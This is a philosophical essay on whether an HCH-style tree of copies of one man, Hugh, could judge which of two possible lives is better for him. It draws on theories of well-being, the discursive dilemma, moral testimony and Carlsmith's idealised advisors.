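Someone could change the design to let each copy develop for years along one path. Each copy would then be what crazy88 and the co-author call an extrapolated agent, meaning the person as he would be after certain changes or experiences, who need not be ideal in any way. A copy who had raised children for ten years would know what fatherhood is like. But he would no longer be an ordinary Hugh, and it isn't obvious how much his enthusiasm should count. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, imagined a version of himself who is addicted to heroin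 and thinks it an excellent idea. He doesn't regard this as a reason for anyone to give him heroin. He would rather judge his possible future experiences by his present values, which can include caring about whether desires he doesn't yet have are satisfied. That approach is sensible for heroin, but in Hugh's case it means that the comparison between the two lives is again made by Hugh at thirty, who has no children.

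### A parliament of Hughs

If no one standpoint can do justice to both lives, perhaps Hugh should keep several and not merge them. *On the limits of idealized values* lists procedures that might idealise a person's attitudes, including negotiation, voting and betting between representatives of different perspectives. One such procedure is the parliament of possible selves that crazy88 and the co-author describe. They adapted it from an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to help with Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The father and the man abroad could both sit in this parliament, each with his own character intact.

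They still have to reach a decision. If each life has one seat, the two men tie. If a hundred members are drawn at random from the lives that Hugh could reach from thirty, and seventy of those lives are spent near home, home will probably win because staying is easier than leaving, which has nothing to do with how good the lives are. The essay warns that random selection could produce a parliament of the mad if most of the lives open to someone would drive him insane.

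Voting can also fail with only three members. Add a monk, and suppose they rank the lives as follows:

- **Father:** home, abroad, monastery
- **Man abroad:** abroad, monastery, home
- **Monk:** monastery, home, abroad

Home beats abroad by two votes to one, abroad beats the monastery by two to one, and the monastery beats home by two to one. The parliament therefore has no consistent view, even though each member does. More information may not help, because the members may disagree about what matters rather than about the facts. Norlin observes that a person can know everything about her options and still have a viewpoint of her own, though people tend to imagine that everyone with full information would see things the same way.

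The members can also trade. The father might agree to Hugh's leaving if Hugh has children abroad, and the man abroad might agree to Hugh's coming home at forty-five. Such a deal needs no common scale, since each side only has to prefer it to what would happen otherwise. But someone has to decide what would happen otherwise, and that choice strengthens one side's position. The deal also produces a third life, when Hugh asked about two, though he might be glad to hear about it if both men would accept it.

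One commenter on the essay raised the main objection by asking why a vote would be acceptable for comparing the lives of one person, when nobody regards it as the final solution to comparing the well-being of different people. crazy88 and the co-author have a partial answer, because they offer the parliament's decision as a way to find out what is good for someone, not as a definition of it. They say that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. The parliament can therefore be useful if it does well in most cases, without having to give a plausible answer in every case as a definition would.

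The same distinction matters for HCH. If Hugh treats the tree's verdict as evidence, he can accept a slightly arbitrary scale and check whether reasonable changes to it alter the result. If HCH is supposed to be the ideal, so that the better life just is the one the tree picks, then k must have a correct value, and the definition of HCH doesn't supply one.

Hugh's tree could hold a debate of this sort, with some copies appointed to speak for the father and others for the man abroad. These copies would have read the diaries without having lived the lives. The debate would help ensure that the root copy heard the case for each life, but he would still have to choose between the lives, either from his own standpoint or by counting votes.

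### Perhaps neither life is better

Another reply to Rosati is that her advisor can't choose because there is no correct answer. Some pairs of lives may not be comparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two such lives are equally good. Suppose Hugh has thought hard and can't call either life better, and then the life abroad improves a little because he gets a room that isn't over a bakery. If the two lives had been equal, the improved one would have to be better than the life at home. If Hugh still can't say which is better, they probably weren't equal. Raz would call them incommensurable. Ruth Chang would say they might be on a par, which she takes to be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome, who defended the additive view of a life as a default, thinks "better" is vague in such cases, much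 as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

Any of these views would help HCH with the hardest pairs, because a tree hasn't failed if there is no answer to find. But if ten root copies split evenly over whether Hugh would be better off happy at home or in prison from the age of thirty-five, something has gone wrong with the tree. All the standpoints should agree on that pair, so HCH doesn't need a common scale to combine their verdicts. Hugh's two actual lives are harder to compare because each makes him into a man who is content with it.

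Incomparability also creates a danger for anyone who uses HCH. A root copy asked which life is better will probably name one, even if the two are incomparable. Hugh might then move to another continent because of the order in which a copy read two reports. The copies should therefore be free to answer "neither", and Hugh should test any definite verdict before relying on it.

He could do this by running several trees that divide the record differently, and varying one fact, such as the age at which he succeeds abroad. Perhaps every tree ranks the life abroad higher if success comes at forty and the life at home higher if it comes at seventy, but the trees disagree for any age between forty-eight and sixty-two. If the age in the record is fifty-five, the trees' rankings give Hugh no reason to prefer either life.

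A range of fourteen years might mean that the lives are incomparable, or that a day isn't long enough for the copies to tell which is better. Hugh could give each copy a week and run the trees again. If the range shrank to two years, most of the disagreement would have come from ignorance. If it stayed at fourteen, he would have some evidence that there is nothing more to find, though copies who are all childless and thirty might miss the same thing however long they read.

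## Whose judgment is a verdict that no copy reached alone?

Suppose Hugh runs ten trees, varying everything he can think of, and every tree ranks the life at home higher. He reads the result and feels nothing. He is thirty and longs to travel, and the best thing in the life at home is reading to children he doesn't have. The ranking may well be right, but it isn't obvious why he should accept it.

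### A good that leaves a person cold

Besides doubting that anyone could compare very different lives, Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Norlin explains why full-information accounts don't guarantee this. The woman who points out her friends' faults has an advisor who empathises with them, and so may want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it. Norlin leaves open the empirical question of whether real people would ignore their advisors in this way.

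Railton accepts a similar requirement, although he defends a full-information account. In a passage quoted in Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021), he writes that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this internalism about a person's good. Railton's advisor easily meets the requirement because he is rational and aware, but Rosati wanted the actual person to be engaged as well.

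Her own version, two-tier internalism, has two conditions, which *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) spells out. Something is good for a person only if she would want it for her actual self under ideal conditions for judging, while imagining that she was about to take that self's place. She must also care about what she would want under those conditions when she is in an ordinary, decent state of mind (awake, sober, and neither depressed nor in a rage). Neither condition requires that the thing itself appeal to her now. Hugh can be unmoved by bedtime stories and still meet the conditions if he cares what his tree would conclude, which he presumably does, since he asked.

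Hawkins doubts that this works for everyone, because people disagree about which conditions make a judgment authoritative. One man might trust a billion copies of himself, while another trusts only his first reaction, however much anyone argues with him. The conditions a person accepts may not be the ones that would reveal what is good for her.

Rosati also worried that becoming fully informed might change a person's motives so much that her informed judgments would have no authority for her. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that these changes are beneficial. The worry hardly applies to HCH, because a copy who has read for a day still has nearly all of Hugh's motives. If the verdict seems foreign to Hugh, a change in some copy's motives isn't the reason.

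Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, thinks the whole requirement is a mistake. Internalism implies, roughly, that nothing can intrinsically improve a person's life unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch rejects five arguments that Rosati gives for this, and adds that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with two-tier internalism. Hedonism illustrates the difficulty. Hawkins describes Maud, an ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, more pleasure would make Maud's life better, but nothing in the theory ensures that she would want it under ideal conditions, or that her wanting it under those conditions would matter to her now. Dorsey (2017) tries to support the requirement in *Why should Welfare ‘Fit’?*, but even he admits that philosophers have had little reason to believe it.

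Yet the intuition behind it is hard to give up. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these things are still intrinsically good for her. But Fanciullo also describes someone who spends his life enjoying food, dancing and books without ever valuing the enjoyment. Surely that life goes better than one spent staring at a wall. Fanciullo concludes that a good must come with some positive feeling, which infants and cats can also have, but that the person needn't approve of the good.

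Hawkins's solution is more useful to Hugh. Hawkins thinks a good that someone already has must engage them in some way. Writing is not an intrinsic good for Samia now, because she writes for a newspaper but gets no pleasure or happiness from it and sees no value in it. But a good that someone could have in the future needn't attract them yet, especially if they would have to change to enjoy it. Martha is an artist whose recurring depressions feed her art. With medication she would make worse art but have a better life, with close relationships that are impossible for her now. Even so, that life may not attract her now.

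If Hawkins is right, Hugh's indifference at breakfast is no objection to the verdict, because what matters is whether the father at forty enjoys reading to his children. The copies can look that up in his diary. They should look for resentment as well as delight, because negative attitudes can alienate a person from something she also likes, as Kelley (2024) argues in *The new internalism about prudential value*. Copies who each read one year of the diary can make this check quite well. But the father and the man abroad may both be engaged by their lives, and then the check gives Hugh no reason to believe the tree's ranking of one above the other.

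### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an advisor whom nobody could recognise. Knowing everything would take a mind far larger than a human one, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows ordinary Joe his ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a mistake "of truly ridiculous severity". Ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or simply become an alien.

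HCH seems much safer. Hugh could talk to any of his billion copies and find a man with his own humor and worries, who had spent the day on a question Hugh could understand. If Hugh asked him why he thought two friends were close, he could check the answer against their letters. But nobody has read the reasoning as a whole. At a day per copy, Hugh would need 111 days to review just the top three levels. If he instead checked a hundred copies at random and found no judgment he would disown, he could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the copies had made one. That could still be as many as 33 million copies, and a single mistake near the root could change the verdict.

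In one way this is worse than the case of galaxy Joe, who knows his reasons and believes his verdict because of them. Hugh's root copy believes that home is better because ten reports support that conclusion, and the copies who wrote those reports each relied on ten others. Every copy may be competent, yet none can explain the verdict. Hugh may also be less careful than Joe, because a world of tiny mirrors would make anyone suspicious, while the tree's verdict reads as if Hugh had written it himself.

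On the other hand, if galaxy Joe's values have gone wrong, ordinary Joe can't find the fault, because he wouldn't understand a description of it. Anyone who suspects a mistake in Hugh's tree can point to the copy who made it, and Hugh can judge for himself whether it is one. For someone who has to decide whether to trust the verdict, this advantage seems more important than having a single mind reach it. However, it doesn't help with faults that aren't in any one copy's work.

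### Two to one, twice

A tree can approve a life that most of its copies would reject. Suppose the life at home is worth choosing if and only if the work is worthwhile and the friendships last, and three copies consider both conditions.

| | Is the work worthwhile? | Do the friendships last? | Is the life worth choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
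| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the root copy takes the majority view on each condition, he approves the life. If he asks for overall verdicts instead, two of the three copies reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No method can always give complete and consistent answers to questions connected like these if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

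Adding copies doesn't help. If 60% of a large group think the work is worthwhile, 60% think the friendships last, and the two opinions are independent, then a majority supports each condition but only 36% of the copies accept both. If the root copy used his ten queries on ten conditions, and the opinions were again independent, only about 35% of the copies would accept all ten even if 90% supported each one. The conflict is also hard to notice in HCH, because one copy usually judges the work and another judges the friendships. Copies B and C would never find out that they reject the life, since neither would have considered both conditions.

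Two copies of one man who read the same pages in the same order would give the same answer, apart from any randomness. But a copy who has spent his day on the father's complaints about the office will probably judge the work more harshly than one who has read letters from grateful customers. So when copies split two to one, they may only have read different pages. People are also inconsistent, as Rozin and Stellar found when students rated the same life twice.

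The tree can be right to approve a life that most copies would reject. Suppose that both conditions are matters of fact, that both are true, and that each copy has a 60% chance of being right about each. In a large tree, the majority will almost certainly be right on both conditions, but a vote on the overall verdict would go the wrong way by about 64% to 36%. Hugh should then side with the tree against most of his copies. Whether friendships last is a matter of fact, but whether the work is worthwhile depends partly on what Hugh values. If the copies disagree because Hugh himself is torn, there may be no right answer for the majority to find. The root copy can at least check for a conflict by using a reserve query to have several copies judge a short account of the whole life, then comparing their vote with the result he worked out from the conditions.

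### Taking the tree's word for it

Philosophers disagree about whether we should rely on other people's judgments of value without understanding the reasons for them. In a 2009 paper on moral testimony, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong, and believes the friend without thinking it through. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it in her own words, judge a similar case that her friend never mentioned, or act for the reason that makes the action right. Hills thinks these are strong reasons to seek understanding instead of deferring.

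Paulina Sliwa answers that people often ask their friends for moral advice and do nothing wrong by it, for instance when they are too involved in a quarrel to judge it fairly. David Enoch argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, a person who insists on using her own judgment puts other people at risk of being wronged.

Enoch's argument has less force for Hugh, who bears most of the risk himself. Sliwa's fits him better, because a childless man who longs to travel may well be too involved to judge fairly between these two lives. But Hills's worry remains. If Hugh stays at home only because the tree ranked that life higher, he won't know what he is staying for. When his daughter is six months old and nobody has slept, he couldn't remind himself of what is good about the life the way another father could, because he would know only how it was ranked.

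Deference can be temporary. Hawkins gives the example of Maria, who has the talent to become an excellent writer but must first get through some excruciating years. Maria could begin by trusting a teacher and see the point later. Hugh could defer in the same way, as long as he eventually comes to see what is good about the life he chose.

Eleanor's friend presumably understands why eating meat is wrong, but in Hugh's tree there may be no one who understands why the life at home is better. Can a group understand something that none of its members understands? In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or a group can know what no member knows.

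Understanding requires more than knowledge, but Hugh's tree would pass several of Hills's tests for it. If someone altered the record so that the daughter never spoke to her father again, the verdict might well change, and the root copy could say why. But his explanation may be wrong, because he may write a tidy account of his ten reports when the result depended on something a copy eight levels down had noticed. Even if the tree as a whole understands why the life at home is better, Hugh is in Eleanor's position until someone explains it to him.

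### Asking until he sees it

One remedy is to let the root copy keep asking why until he sees the reasons for himself. At ten minutes per exchange, he could ask 48 questions in an eight-hour day, which is enough if the verdict depends on a few large considerations. For example, the man abroad might be proud of his success but write every Christmas that he has no one to tell about it, and Hugh would recognise himself at once. The method fails if the verdict depends on ten thousand small considerations, none of which would persuade anybody on its own.

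Seeing a reason can also feel like being talked into something. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change enlightenment afterwards, but it might still be brainwashing. Carlsmith suggests that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The root copy could test for this by having other copies make the best case for the life abroad. If he comes to see the reasons for that life just as clearly, he has learned little from seeing the reasons for either. The test isn't perfect, because people tend to love whatever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

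*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, offers a different remedy in its search for a way to evaluate futures that are too complicated for people today to judge. A person hands the judgment to a slightly later version of herself whom she trusts, who hands it to a slightly later one, and so on. Each version only has to decide whether she would judge better tomorrow, after another day of reading and thinking in safe surroundings, so none of them has to assess a mind very different from her own.

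Hugh could read both lives over a chain of 67 handovers, one for each working day, and the last Hugh would then have read everything. Suppose that 99.9% of what he values survives each handover, and that nothing he loses comes back. After 67 handovers he would still have about 94% of his original values. After ten years of daily handovers he would have less than 3%, even if no Hugh in the chain distrusted his successor. A short chain looks fairly safe, but a long one could lead by small steps to galaxy Joe. Even in a short chain, the last Hugh would have both lives in his head, so he would face Rosati's problem about comparing them.

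Hugh might want somebody to check each handover, but Carlsmith shows that more checks can always be added. He imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and never take a step that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after a thousand years of thought. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checks. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number, and pictures an army of ghostly Joes who can't move because they are always waiting for more supervisors.

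HCH ends this regress by setting a limit, for instance ten levels and a day for each copy. Someone who uses the tree as a tool can stop there because an eleventh level would take too much work or probably wouldn't change the answer. But someone who uses it to define enlightened judgment has to explain why the limit should be ten levels rather than eleven. They could avoid this if every larger tree gave the same verdict, but a stable answer can still be bad, like the brainwashing answer that cousin_it worried about. Carlsmith makes a similar point about procedures that people endorse after undergoing them. Someone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also convince him that the process had enlightened him.

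### Evidence or definition?

How much these problems matter depends on whether Hugh treats the verdict as evidence about his good, like a doctor's opinion, or as what makes a life good for him. Loeb identifies two intuitions behind full-information theories: that a person's good is linked to her motivations, and that her fully informed motivations improve on her uninformed ones. To use the tree as evidence, Hugh only has to think it is better informed than he is. If the verdict is what makes a life good for him, it must also express what he cares about, and it isn't clear that a verdict no copy reached alone expresses what anyone cares about.

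If the verdict is only evidence of what is good for Hugh, the discursive dilemma is a good reason to hold another vote, and the unread reasoning is a good reason for spot checks. Both problems are more serious if the verdict defines his good. The life at home could then be better for him by definition even though two thirds of his copies would reject it. Adding an eleventh level to the imaginary tree could also make it the worse life without changing anything in either life.

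Kelley's 2021 paper contains a further argument against definitions of this sort. In a graduate seminar, Felicity becomes convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She then has a happy marriage, loving children and many friends. Mallory reaches the same conclusion in a similar seminar, but then spends her life in a secret prison where guards torture her daily. Felicity's life after the seminar is plainly better for her than Mallory's is for Mallory. But if what is good for a person is whatever she would believe to be good for her, neither life is better, because neither woman believes that anything is good or bad for her. If Hugh had been persuaded in that seminar, a billion copies of him would answer "neither" when asked which of any two lives is better.

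A defender of HCH could have the copies consider which life Hugh would want, since people still have desires after such a seminar. This is a sensible change, but somebody would then have to decide which of Hugh's attitudes matter before anyone runs the tree, and HCH was supposed to take all its values from Hugh.

Treating the verdict as evidence also has a drawback, because Hugh must say what it is evidence of. If hedonism is true, the copies should estimate how much pleasure each life contains. If a life-satisfaction theory is true, they should forecast Hugh's own judgment. If his good is what he would want with full information, they should estimate that, but there is nothing to estimate if nobody could be fully informed about both lives. Hugh therefore still has to choose among these theories, even if he uses HCH.

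Carlsmith thinks hypothetical selves are only advisors, and that each person has to choose how far to defer to them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self's values. Hugh can also reject an advisor's values, but if the diaries show that the man abroad is lonely for thirty years, choosing a different advisor won't change that. Hugh may have to decide for himself how much the man's loneliness should count against the freedom he has abroad.

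If Hugh had felt dread at breakfast when he read that he should stay at home, he could have asked the copies to find out what he was dreading and whether the father ever suffered from it. Asking makes sense if the verdict is evidence about his good, because his dread may reflect something that the copies missed. If the verdict defines his good, his dread can show only that his feelings don't yet match it.
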